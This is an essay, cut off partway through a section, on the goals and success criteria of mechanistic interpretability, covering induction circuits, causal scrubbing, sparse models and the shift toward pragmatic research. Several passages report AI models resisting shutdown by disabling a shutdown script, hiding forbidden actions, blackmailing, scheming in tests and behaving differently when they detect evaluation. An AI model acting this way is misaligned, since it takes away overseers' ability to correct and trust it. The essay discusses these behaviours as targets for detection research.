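# What counts as understanding an AI model: the goals of interpretability research, its tests of success, and whether its tools have outrun agreement on them

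## What interpretability tools do, and why "understanding" needs a definition

Interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that tries to explain what a trained model has learned and why it behaves as it does. It is needed because engineers design the process by which a neural network learns without specifying what it will learn. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network does its task well, but a person can learn almost nothing about how the network does the task by reading them. Mechanistic interpretability, a part of this field, looks for the internal parts and steps that produce a model's behaviour.

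Researchers now have many tools for interpreting AI models, but much less agreement on what a finished explanation should contain or how to tell whether it is correct.

### From text to prediction

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; the name "Dursley", for instance, may become "D", "urs" and "ley". It then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds something to the vector at every position and leaves the rest in place. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write this as a running sum. For a model with two layers it comes to

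h₂ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂

where h₀ is the starting vector, a₁ and a₂ are what the attention heads in each layer add, and m₁ and m₂ are what the MLPs add.

Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. Each position produces a query, a key and a value. When the query at a later position matches the key at an earlier one, the head copies the earlier position's value to the later position. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The numbers computed along the way are called activations, and they vary with the input, unlike the weights, which are fixed once training ends.

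### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

Many neurons, each a single number among the activations, are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for meaning in features instead of single neurons. "Feature" can refer to a property of the input, such as being written in French, or to the internal unit that represents this property, often a direction in the space of activations.

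The superposition hypothesis may explain why these units don't correspond to individual neurons. If a network stores more features than it has neurons, it has to represent them as overlapping directions, nearly but not exactly at right angles, so any one neuron takes part in many features. This remains a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues point to work in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the network had enough neurons for every feature.

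Two common tools analyze a model's activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations at some layer. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few units from a very large set. Researchers hope that each unit has one meaning. Neither tool alone shows that the model uses the information found.

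For that, researchers interfere with the network. Ablation removes a part's activation, often by setting it to zero, and patching replaces it with the activation that the same part had on another input. Either way, the effect of the part is a difference:

effect = M(normal run) − M(run with the part changed)

where M is some score of the output, such as the margin between the right answer and a wrong one. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations to push behaviour one way, for example towards refusing requests. Many of these experiments aim to find a circuit, a subset of the network's parts and connections that, on the researchers' account, carries out one behaviour.

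### A worked example: the induction circuit

One much-studied circuit completes repeated patterns. Given the tokens A B C A B, a model should predict C, because C followed B the first time. In a small transformer with two layers and no MLPs, two attention heads do this together.

1. A previous-token head in the first layer copies to each position some information about the token before it. The position of C now holds a trace of B.
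2. In the second layer, an induction head at the second B forms a query that matches positions holding a trace of B. The position of C matches.
3. The induction head copies C from there to the final position, which raises the score of C as the next token.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that came after the previous occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raise that token's score (copying). Random tokens matter because a memorised table of common word pairs would not help predict them.

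The same team, at the AI company Anthropic, then proposed the much broader hypothesis that induction heads may produce most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text. They followed 34 models through training and ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but acknowledged that it was mainly correlational for large models.

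### Five things "we understand this" can mean

A researcher who says "we understand the induction circuit" could mean at least five things, and some are better supported by evidence than others.

Understanding a model could mean being able to name its parts. Researchers can do this fairly easily in a two-layer model. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes picking out the relevant heads, in a model with eight per layer, by looking at their attention patterns. Understanding could also mean knowing a rule that predicts the model's output on new inputs. This is possible at least for repeated random sequences, where someone can use the rule to predict the next token before running the model.

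The researcher could also use "understanding" to mean control. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test on language models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, which had to learn artificial token sequences from context. Zeroing the output of every induction head reduced the two smaller models' performance to chance, while zeroing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect. This is good evidence that the induction heads matter, but much weaker evidence that anyone knows how they work, because a person can stop a radio by pulling a fuse without knowing how the radio works.

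A harder standard is to rebuild the algorithm, so that the researchers' description can stand in for the real computation. The causal scrubbing post tested this by replacing every input that a hypothesis treats as irrelevant with the corresponding activation from an unrelated text. If the hypothesis is right, the model should predict as well as before. On tokens where induction tends to help, the intact two-layer model had a loss (a penalty for poor predictions) of 0.160. Feeding unrelated text to its induction heads raised the loss to 0.213. The standard three-step explanation restored only 35% of that difference.

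The hypothesis's separate claims did better when tested one at a time, with 90% for the values, 79% for the keys and 51% for the queries. The investigators then widened the hypothesis to include the other first-layer heads and one more preceding token, which raised the overall figure to 62% and then 76%. Letting several first-layer heads run untouched raised it to 91%, but that version explains less about what those heads do. These results cover one small model and a selected set of tokens. When asked to guess how much the standard account would restore, some of the researchers behind the original induction work came roughly close to the 35% result. Still, that account left most of the effect unexplained, even though it identifies the right parts, predicts the pattern and can guide experimenters in choosing what to break.

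The last meaning is that nothing else explains the behaviour, and the evidence for it is the weakest. The control with random heads helps, but the 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance after the ablation, so either the experimenters had missed some induction heads or other parts of the network were contributing. Olsson and colleagues also warned that a confounding factor could explain their correlations in large models.

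None of the five covers why training builds the circuit, though knowing that could reasonably be called understanding too. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, using a minimal task and a modified transformer. They proved that training in this setting stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weights, observed that only three of those dimensions account for the induction head, and found that the time until it appears grows with the square of the context length.

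### Goal, criterion, metric and tool

Researchers misunderstand each other less when they distinguish between explanatory goals, success criteria, metrics and tools. An explanatory goal is what an explanation should provide, whether a full account, a prediction, a fix, a safety check or insight for a particular person. A success criterion is the condition the explanation must meet to count as right, or as good enough. A metric is a number researchers use to check whether the explanation meets that criterion. A tool is the procedure they apply to the network.

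The goal of the causal scrubbing work was a full account of one behaviour. The criterion was that the account should preserve the model's performance and be specific about what each part does. The metric, the percentage of restored loss, measures only the first requirement (and is not a true percentage, since it can fall below zero or exceed 100). This is why the investigators, after reaching 91%, looked for a more specific hypothesis and were content with one that scored 86%, which would seem like a step backwards if the metric were the whole criterion.

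The confusion does more harm when a whole field shares it. Barez and colleagues observe that SAEs, circuits and steering vectors can all be used to steer a model. Yet researchers grade SAEs on how accurately and sparsely they rebuild activations, circuits on how much of a behaviour they recover, and steering vectors on how far behaviour shifts. Nobody can tell from these scores which tool steers best. Nobody can tell from a low reconstruction error whether an SAE's units explain anything, either, because that depends on a criterion for explanation that researchers still have to state.

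### An old complaint

Researchers raised this problem before they were using SAEs or studying induction heads. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that papers often called models interpretable without saying what they meant. Lipton reasoned that either everyone shared a definition that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined and the claims had a "quasi-scientific character". Lipton's reading of the literature suggested the second.

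Lipton found five motives behind the demand for interpretability: trust, causal knowledge, transfer to new situations, useful information for a human decision-maker, and fair or ethical decisions. One of Lipton's examples shows that an accurate model can still fall short of these goals. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. The prediction was correct for past records, but if a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, asthmatic patients would have lost the care that kept their risk low.

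What makes a model interpretable was just as unsettled. Some researchers meant transparency, and Lipton distinguished three kinds. A model could be transparent because a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, because each part has an intuitive meaning, or because its training algorithm has known guarantees. Other researchers meant post-hoc explanation, which gives useful information about a decision without showing how the model reached it, as people do when they give reasons for their choices. The popular belief that linear models are more interpretable than neural networks holds under some of these definitions but not others, since nobody can step through a linear model with a vast number of inputs in reasonable time. Lipton warned that explanations tuned to satisfy people could be plausible but misleading, and asked that every claim of interpretability specify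 a definition.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, shifted the focus from definitions to evidence. They complained that most evaluation rested on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They argued that people need explanations when a problem is incompletely specified. For example, nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, or reduce fairness to a complete formula. They proposed three levels of evaluation because what is left unspecified differs from case to case, and the test should differ with it.

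| Level | Who takes part | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts in the field | The real task, or part of it | Doctors diagnose patients with the help of the explanation |
| Human-grounded | Lay people | A simplified task | People see an explanation and an input, and predict the model's output |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A formal proxy | Researchers compare how sparse two models are |

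The simpler levels of evaluation depend on the more demanding ones. Sparsity is a sensible proxy only if human studies have already shown that people can do more with sparser explanations, and Doshi-Velez and Kim listed the search for such links among the field's open problems. In the meantime, they asked researchers to match the evaluation to the claim. By that rule, the reconstruction and sparsity scores that researchers now report for SAEs support claims about a proxy, and any claim beyond that needs additional tests. The field was already active in 2017, when a Google Scholar search found more than 20,000 publications related to interpretability from the preceding five years.

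*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) described both papers as responses to a lack of consensus on the field's definition, aims and practices, and reported that technical flaws in several approaches had since come to light. Researchers still make the same complaint six years later, though many of the methods it first concerned have fallen out of use. Orgad, Barez and colleagues write in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) that the field lacks evaluation criteria rather than methods. In mainstream machine learning, a new method has to show gains on an established benchmark, and they find no comparable signal of success in interpretability.

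*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) assesses four types of method against three scientific standards: falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability. The methods are SAEs, probes, attention-based explanations and concept bottleneck models, which base their decisions on concepts that people chose in advance. None meets all three standards, and attention-based explanations meet none. Barez and colleagues sort current work into six research orientations and propose five dimensions for evaluating it. They add that researchers do not use even the terms "concept" and "feature" consistently.

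These are expert judgements, and several come from papers that argue for a remedy. They contain three claims that need separate tests. The first is that researchers often do not say what their explanations are for. The second is that researchers do not share criteria, so two researchers with the same goal would accept different evidence. The third is that tools are developing faster than agreement on goals or criteria.

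Any of these could be false while the others are true. Researchers might each have a clear goal but use different criteria because their goals differ, and then it would be wrong to ask for a single shared criterion. A claim about relative speed needs a comparison across years, so a complaint from a single year can't establish it, however often people repeat it.

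## The view that understanding means complete reverse engineering

The most demanding standard for understanding a model comes from software. Compiling a program turns readable source code into a binary, a file of machine instructions that a computer can run but hardly anyone can read. A skilled programmer can sometimes work backwards from the binary to something like the original code. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic compared their study of transformers to this process. A network's weights correspond to the binary, and the researcher tries to recover the algorithm in readable form.

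Unlike a binary, a neural network was not compiled from source code that somebody wrote, so researchers have to assume that it contains something readable to recover. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi state this assumption as the hypothesis that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand.

Olah and colleagues had supplied much of the vocabulary a year earlier in *Zoom In* (2020), an essay on image classifiers. They claimed that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. In one circuit they described, a car detector combined the outputs of detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels, and responded most strongly when the wheels were at the bottom.

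Tracing connections in this way is meant to settle questions that correlations can't. A 2023 essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the online series where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes its work, gives the example of a network that detects dog heads. Just before the layer with the dog-head detector, the network has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A probe trained on that earlier layer will seem to find a dog-head detector there, because those parts together predict a dog's head very well, but the layer doesn't contain one.

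### Why a partial account may not be enough

By 2025 some groups, including Google DeepMind's, had turned to more practical goals. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) defends the original goal of fully understanding how networks work. Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argues that a model's behaviour often fits several explanations. A model that behaves well in every test may be well-behaved, or it may be scheming, which means hiding its aims from its developers. Gao compares behavioural testing to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time. Each experiment gives the programmer a little information, and the results can add up to a misleading picture. A proper debugger shows what the program is doing, and the programmer often discovers several wrong assumptions at once.

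Gao also worries about fixes that work for unknown reasons. Someone who repairs software by switching settings on and off until it runs can't predict when it will break again. Future AI systems will probably differ a lot from current ones, so Gao wants knowledge that will carry over to them, or at least knowledge researchers can use to tell when a safety method is about to fail.

Both arguments count against partial explanations. If an account recovers 90% of a model's performance, the missing 10% could be harmless noise, or it could include a rare behaviour that matters more than everything else. The percentage doesn't distinguish between them, because a failure on one input in a million barely changes an average.

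One commenter on Gao's post used this reasoning to object to the goal itself. The commenter argued that no person can hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Yet answering even one question with certainty would require all of it, to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer. The commenter also asked why the project should be called ambitious if researchers settle for good but fallible arguments. I think the objection shows that certainty is out of reach, but it doesn't defeat the research programme, because an account can make hidden failures much less likely without ruling them out.

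### Loose measures first, stricter ones later

Gao admits that nobody has a watertight definition of full understanding, but points out that AI capabilities advanced rapidly without an agreed definition of general intelligence. Gao argues that researchers need a way to measure progress instead, and proposes two.

Feature quality depends on whether people can understand the units. To test this, researchers write an explanation of when a feature activates, use it to predict the feature's activations, and replace the real values with the predictions. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before. A circuit is faithful if it is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, which researchers test with causal scrubbing or a successor to it.

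The strictest versions of these tests are currently useless for comparing methods, because every existing technique scores zero. Gao therefore wants to start with weaker versions and tighten them as techniques improve. Gao acknowledges that researchers have little incentive to meet the stricter tests, because a circuit that passes one looks no more impressive than an older circuit that passed a looser one. The plan also depends on the same methods doing well on both the loose and the strict tests, which nobody can check while all the strict scores are zero.

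On this view, understanding the induction circuit requires describing every contributing part, including the additional first-layer heads, precisely enough that the description could replace the real computation on any text. By this standard, the usual three-step account, which did poorly under causal scrubbing, is a good start but not yet an explanation.

### Training models that are easier to read

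If ordinary networks are too tangled to reverse-engineer, researchers can try training less tangled ones. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest entries in every weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few connections and it is harder for the model to spread one concept over many neurons.

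They then chose 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one, holding everything outside the circuit at its average activation. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with equal overall performance. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

One of these circuits closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and nine connections.

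1. An early MLP layer computes two values at the opening mark. One is positive for any quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first value as its key, so the final position attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second value to the final position, where it determines which mark the model predicts.

A circuit for counting nested brackets provides better evidence of understanding, because it led the researchers to a prediction that could have proved false. The model detects opening brackets, averages this signal over the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. If that is how it works, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list as though it were flat. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

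Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the most capable systems. They chose the three circuits they interpreted by hand because these looked simple, and each took about a day. They hope to learn which circuits to look for in larger models, or to train a sparse model alongside a dense one with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations. In an early test of the bridges, changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark also shifted the dense model's prediction in the expected direction.

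Studying a few well-chosen circuits reveals little about the rest of a model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers and removed them one at a time. A language model used the text positions most affected by each removal to write a short rule for when the weight matters. To pass, a rule had to reliably account, on new text, for at least 75% of the effect of removing the weight, with no more than 25% coming from positions the rule excluded.

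| Model | Weights | Share of nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Python code model from Gao and colleagues | Sparse | 15% |
| Model trained on simple stories | Sparse | 9.6% |
| Model trained on simple stories, same design | Dense | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | Dense | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but even in the best case, 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable rule for when they matter. Even a good rule doesn't describe what the weight contributes to the computation.

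### Dividing up the weights

Most people want to understand models that already exist. Researchers can apply SAEs to these models, but SAEs divide up activations and don't explain how the weights produced them. Parameter decomposition divides up the weights instead. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the approach with three requirements.

1. **The components must add up to the original weights.** If θ is the list of all the network's weights, then θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C. Each component P is a list of the same length, and can have zeros wherever it contributes nothing.
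2. **Each input should need as few components as possible.** The method estimates how much each component affects the output on a given input. It keeps only the most influential ones and trains the components so that those alone reproduce the network's output.
3. **Each component should be simple.** The method penalises components that spread over more layers, or involve more independent directions within a layer, than they need to.

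No single requirement is enough. Infinitely many sets of components add up to the same weights. Treating the whole network as one component gives the correct sum and uses only one component per input, but that component isn't simple. A neuron-by-neuron description is perfectly accurate but needlessly long, and many of its parts are polysemantic. Together, the requirements apply the minimum description length principle that the best account of some data is the shortest one that reproduces it.

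Braun and colleagues argue that components which meet all three requirements should be called the network's mechanisms. If a network has one mechanism for the fact that the sky is blue, the mechanism's weights form a single component even if they are scattered over several layers. Deleting that component should change the output when, and only when, the network uses the fact.

This gives "mechanism" a definition that doesn't mention features. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (Sharkey, 2025) then defines a feature as a property of the input that activates particular mechanisms. That reverses the order in *Zoom In*, where features came first and circuits connected them. The change matters because researchers had no principled way to decide whether an SAE unit was one feature or several.

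The definition had a loophole. It allowed a separate component for every training text, each built only to give the right output on that text, plus a leftover component to make the sum come out right. Every input would need just one component and the output would be exact, but the result would be a lookup table unrelated to how the network works. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) closes the loophole by requiring that, on any input, the unimportant components can be removed in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output. The lookup table fails this stricter test because leaving in components made for other texts would disrupt the computation.

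Nobody can try every combination, so their method includes an adversary, an optimisation procedure that searches for the most damaging removals. They applied it to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. For efficiency, they split each weight matrix W into small pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how far the incoming activations point along one direction and adds a corresponding amount of another direction to the output. About 10,000 pieces ended up in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each position in a text. Many pieces had recognisable roles, and the researchers changed the model's predictions of emoticons as intended by editing one piece.

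The decomposition is still far from a complete account. With only the important pieces switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training computation. The adversary also easily found sets of supposedly unimportant pieces that are very important when removed together. On a scale where zero means no change, its removals moved the model's predictions by 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and by 40.2 after 320.

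Bushnaq and colleagues do not think a decomposition should survive every attack, because an adversary can exploit random noise in parts that the model is hardly using. They do not fully answer how much robustness is enough, but suggest considering which removals a researcher would realistically want to make. This is sensible, but it makes the standard for a complete account depend on how people plan to use it. They also lack a principled measure of how simple a component is. Since simplicity is part of the definition of a mechanism, a different measure could yield different mechanisms.

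The method does recover the right answer in a case where researchers already know it. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied an earlier version to a tiny transformer trained only to do induction, and recovered the expected two-step circuit. Five of the six weight matrices needed a single piece each. The sixth, which supplies the values that the second head copies, needed 11, probably because the copied information must distinguish between 128 possible tokens.

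Larger models have required compromises. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied the approach to Qwen-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, by tying each piece of a weight matrix to a feature in the activations. Their main comparison decomposed one matrix in each of three models. On a 2-billion-parameter model, a language model acting as judge could pick out the example that didn't belong to a piece 62% of the time. For pieces found with the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, it succeeded 20% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. But Cao and colleagues left out the earlier training terms that applied to the weights themselves and to independent removals, because they found that these had mixed or negative effects. Their pieces are easier to interpret at this scale but are less clearly mechanisms in the sense that Braun and colleagues defined.

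### A target for 2027

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a timeline for this kind of research in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). The long-term aim was to give advanced models something like a brain scan, to reveal flaws such as tendencies to deceive or seek power. Amodei bet that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years. Anthropic's goal for 2027 was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems".

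This is a weaker goal than complete reverse engineering, since a doctor can find a tumour on a scan without knowing how every cell works. Researchers were still far from reaching it in 2025. Amodei reported that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, the researchers had found at most about 3% of the model's concepts.

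With 2027 weeks away, the evidence doesn't suggest the field is about to reach the goal. Barez and colleagues write in their November 2026 survey that methods for explaining models' internals have lagged behind the models' abilities, and that it is unclear whether current mechanistic approaches can deal with the most serious failures that behavioural tests miss. Amodei also never specified what share of problems would count as "most", or how to count the problems the tools had missed, so a claim of success would be hard to check.

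### Are networks too complex to explain from the bottom up?

A month after Amodei's essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the project is fundamentally mistaken. They regard neural networks as complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact through weak, nonlinear connections. Scientists rarely explain such systems by starting from their smallest parts. Meteorologists do not track every molecule in the atmosphere to predict the weather, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron.

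Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind might take up less than a kilobyte. If so short an explanation were adequate, they argue, the model itself could probably have been far smaller. Shortening the explanation also means dropping unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. As evidence, they cite a 2023 study of DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. The study took months of intensive work, yet the parts of the model it identified performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down, with patterns of activity across many neurons as the basic unit.

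The argument about size is weaker than it looks. Engineers can't summarise a large operating system in a paragraph, but they understand it well enough to repair it because they can look up one part at a time and know how the parts fit together. A complete account of a network could be very long and still provide understanding, as long as its pieces are readable and can be combined. This is why Bushnaq and colleagues care so much about being able to remove components in any combination. Without that property, correct explanations of individual inputs may not combine into a correct explanation of the model. A mechanistic account can also reveal unusual cases. The bracket-counting circuit led researchers to one, though in a very small model.

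Another reply to the comparison with meteorology is that mechanisms exist at many levels. The heart is part of the mechanism that circulates blood, and it has its own mechanism of valves and muscle. A meteorologist who explains a storm by the meeting of warm and cold air has described a mechanism without mentioning molecules. In the same way, a researcher could explain a network through its large components and examine the small ones only when necessary. Bushnaq and colleagues similarly propose that their method could produce a single decomposition that offers both short, simplified descriptions and longer, more accurate ones.

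I find this reply more convincing as a defence of mechanistic explanation than of completeness. A coarse description is safe to rely on only if the details it omits contain no surprises, and someone has to check them to know that. Some supporters of the ambitious goal accept that it may fail. Gao and colleagues write that capable models might perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

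### Could anyone find the circuits?

Even if a network contains a neat circuit for every behaviour, finding it might take too long. A network with n parts has 2ⁿ possible subsets, which is about a million for 20 parts and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for 300. Researchers need a faster method than checking every subset. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied whether one can exist, using complexity theory, which classifies problems by how fast the necessary work grows with the size of the input. They proved that many circuit-finding problems are intractable even for simple multilayer perceptrons, and that many remain so when an approximate answer would do.

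These proofs concern the worst case. Under standard assumptions, no efficient method works on every possible network, but the networks that training produces could be easier. Adolfi and colleagues also identified more modest problems that are tractable, such as finding a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which reproduces the behaviour and has at least one part it can't do without. But every other part might be superfluous, so such a circuit may explain very little.

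Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for a stronger result, a circuit that stops matching the full network if any single part is removed. They use software that can prove that a circuit matches the network for every input in a continuous range, whereas most researchers test only a sample. In their experiments on vision models, circuits found by sampling stopped matching the network after tiny changes to the input, while the proven circuits matched it throughout the range.

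Even this stronger condition does not guarantee the smallest circuit. Hadad and colleagues give an example with three parts, two of which cancel each other out. Removing just one of the two breaks the circuit, so each looks essential, but removing both leaves a single part that works on its own. Their search for a circuit that meets the condition can also require a number of proofs that grows with the square of the network's size. A network with a million parts could need about a trillion proofs.

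## The view that understanding is measured by usefulness on a stated task

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from its earlier goal of complete reverse engineering over the previous year. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote that progress had disappointed them, in their own work and in other people's, and that interpretability researchers should show they can help with problems outside interpretability. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Neel Nanda, said more bluntly that the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

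The team had run into several technical obstacles. SAEs leave part of every activation unexplained, and larger SAEs keep revealing concepts that were in the reconstruction error of smaller ones. When researchers remove one part of a network, other parts may compensate, which can hide what the removed part did. Current models also write long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, while most circuit research still studies how a model predicts a single token.

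Nanda and colleagues want people to judge reverse engineering, like any other method, by what it achieves on tasks. They call it one bet among several and don't want everyone to abandon it.

### Choosing a task

The team ultimately wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, to turn out well. Nobody can measure progress on this directly, because AGI doesn't exist yet. Nanda and colleagues therefore derive from this aim a narrower goal that they can test on a current model. One of their examples concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

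1. People need to know whether future models are aligned, meaning that they act as their developers intend.
2. Tests can show this only if models behave the same way in tests as in ordinary use. The team calls an intermediate goal of this kind a North Star.
3. Researchers take a current model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, and try to suppress the difference. This is the proxy task.

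A proxy task is worth having only if success would persuade researchers that they had come closer to the North Star. Even then, it can mislead them. A lie detector that catches only open admissions, such as "I should lie now", would score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that lies more carefully. Nanda and colleagues want researchers to keep looking for ways to succeed at the task without getting closer to the goal, and to change the task if they find any.

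Researchers should then try the easiest methods first and develop new ones only when those fail. The team did this when it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sometimes resisted being shut down. The model was solving a series of maths problems on a computer, and a message warned that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like an attempt at self-preservation.

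The investigators began by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. This suggested that the model was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. To test this, they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, and Gemini then complied every time. They didn't need to examine the model's activations. Their explanation may not apply to other models, because Palisade, another research group, found that some Codex models, which specialise in coding, occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt.

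Projects can also start from curiosity, in which case Nanda and colleagues suggest exploring for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task that tests the findings. The test should not depend on interpretability's own concepts. Finding an SAE unit that seems to represent evaluation awareness is weak evidence, but showing that a steering vector made from test-like prompts changes how often a model resorts to blackmail is better evidence.

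The team now works on much more than mechanistic interpretability in the usual sense. Its members classify research by whether it uses a model's internals and whether it aims to explain anything, and they are willing to take on any research that does at least one of the two.

| | Aims to explain behaviour | Has another aim |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the model's internals | Mechanistic interpretability, such as finding a circuit | Monitoring with probes, or steering |
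| Uses only inputs and outputs | Reading the chain of thought | Ordinary machine learning |

This approach depends on beliefs about when AGI will arrive. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and especially values work that would help if AGI arrives in two to five. Someone confident that AGI is many decades away has less reason to hurry, although Nanda and colleagues think frequent tests would speed up research even then.

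### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) describes the company's former agenda as "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models".

Over the past year, the team has shifted towards work that it expects to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to detect misaligned behaviour that a model does not reveal in its written reasoning, and to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does some basic science, including new work that describes models' cognition at several levels of abstraction.

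Part of the reason is that models have begun to cause trouble outside the laboratory. Lindsey mentions cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets and cases in which a model tried to hide a forbidden action. Investigators have to explain these incidents to the public, and they often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted or which parts of its situation influenced the decision.

Lindsey also worries that black-box methods, which rely on a model's outputs and written reasoning, will become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. White-box methods, which inspect activations, could still work when the written reasoning leaves out something important.

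The two companies thus reached similar policies for partly different reasons. DeepMind's researchers were impressed by how much they could learn from the chain of thought, and no longer believed that looking at internals was inherently more rigorous. A year later, Lindsey argued for looking at internals partly out of fear that the chain of thought would become less useful.

### Goal, audience and action

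Outside the companies, Orgad and colleagues have proposed a standard that covers more than AI safety. They call interpretability work actionable if it leads someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of a goal outside interpretability. That goal could be a safer model, a faster one, or a better medical diagnosis.

Under their checklist, researchers should define a goal, identify an audience and propose a concrete action. Suppose researchers find that a clinical model relies on patients' demographic details. The goal might be to prevent unfair diagnoses. One audience would be the hospital's engineers, who might need to know which component to change. Another would be a doctor, who might need to know only which predictions to override. Neither would know what to do from a finding that "layers 7 and 9 interact together", an example from Orgad and colleagues.

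The rest of the checklist is about evidence. Researchers should carry out the proposed action themselves where possible, on a realistic model with realistic data, and compare it with standard alternatives such as prompting (giving the model written instructions) and fine-tuning (training it further). The action should also work in other settings without damaging the model's other abilities.

Orgad and colleagues rate the progress of a piece of work on two scales, how precisely the researchers specify an action and how well they have tested it. Much of the early research on circuits rates low on both, but Orgad and colleagues still consider it essential because other people built on it. They object to the lack of incentives to go further. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers drew criticism from at least one reviewer for being insufficiently actionable.

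On this view, an account of the induction circuit must help someone do something outside interpretability, preferably better than simpler methods would allow. As a possible example, Orgad and colleagues point out that knowledge of induction heads influenced the design of Mamba, a later alternative to the transformer.

The usual three-step explanation, though incomplete, was enough for Mamba's designers to identify an ability that rival designs lacked.

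### Does looking inside a model pay?

DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 improving the reconstruction and sparsity scores of SAEs, its favourite tool, without learning what an SAE with a given score would be useful for. It then tested SAEs before changing its research direction.

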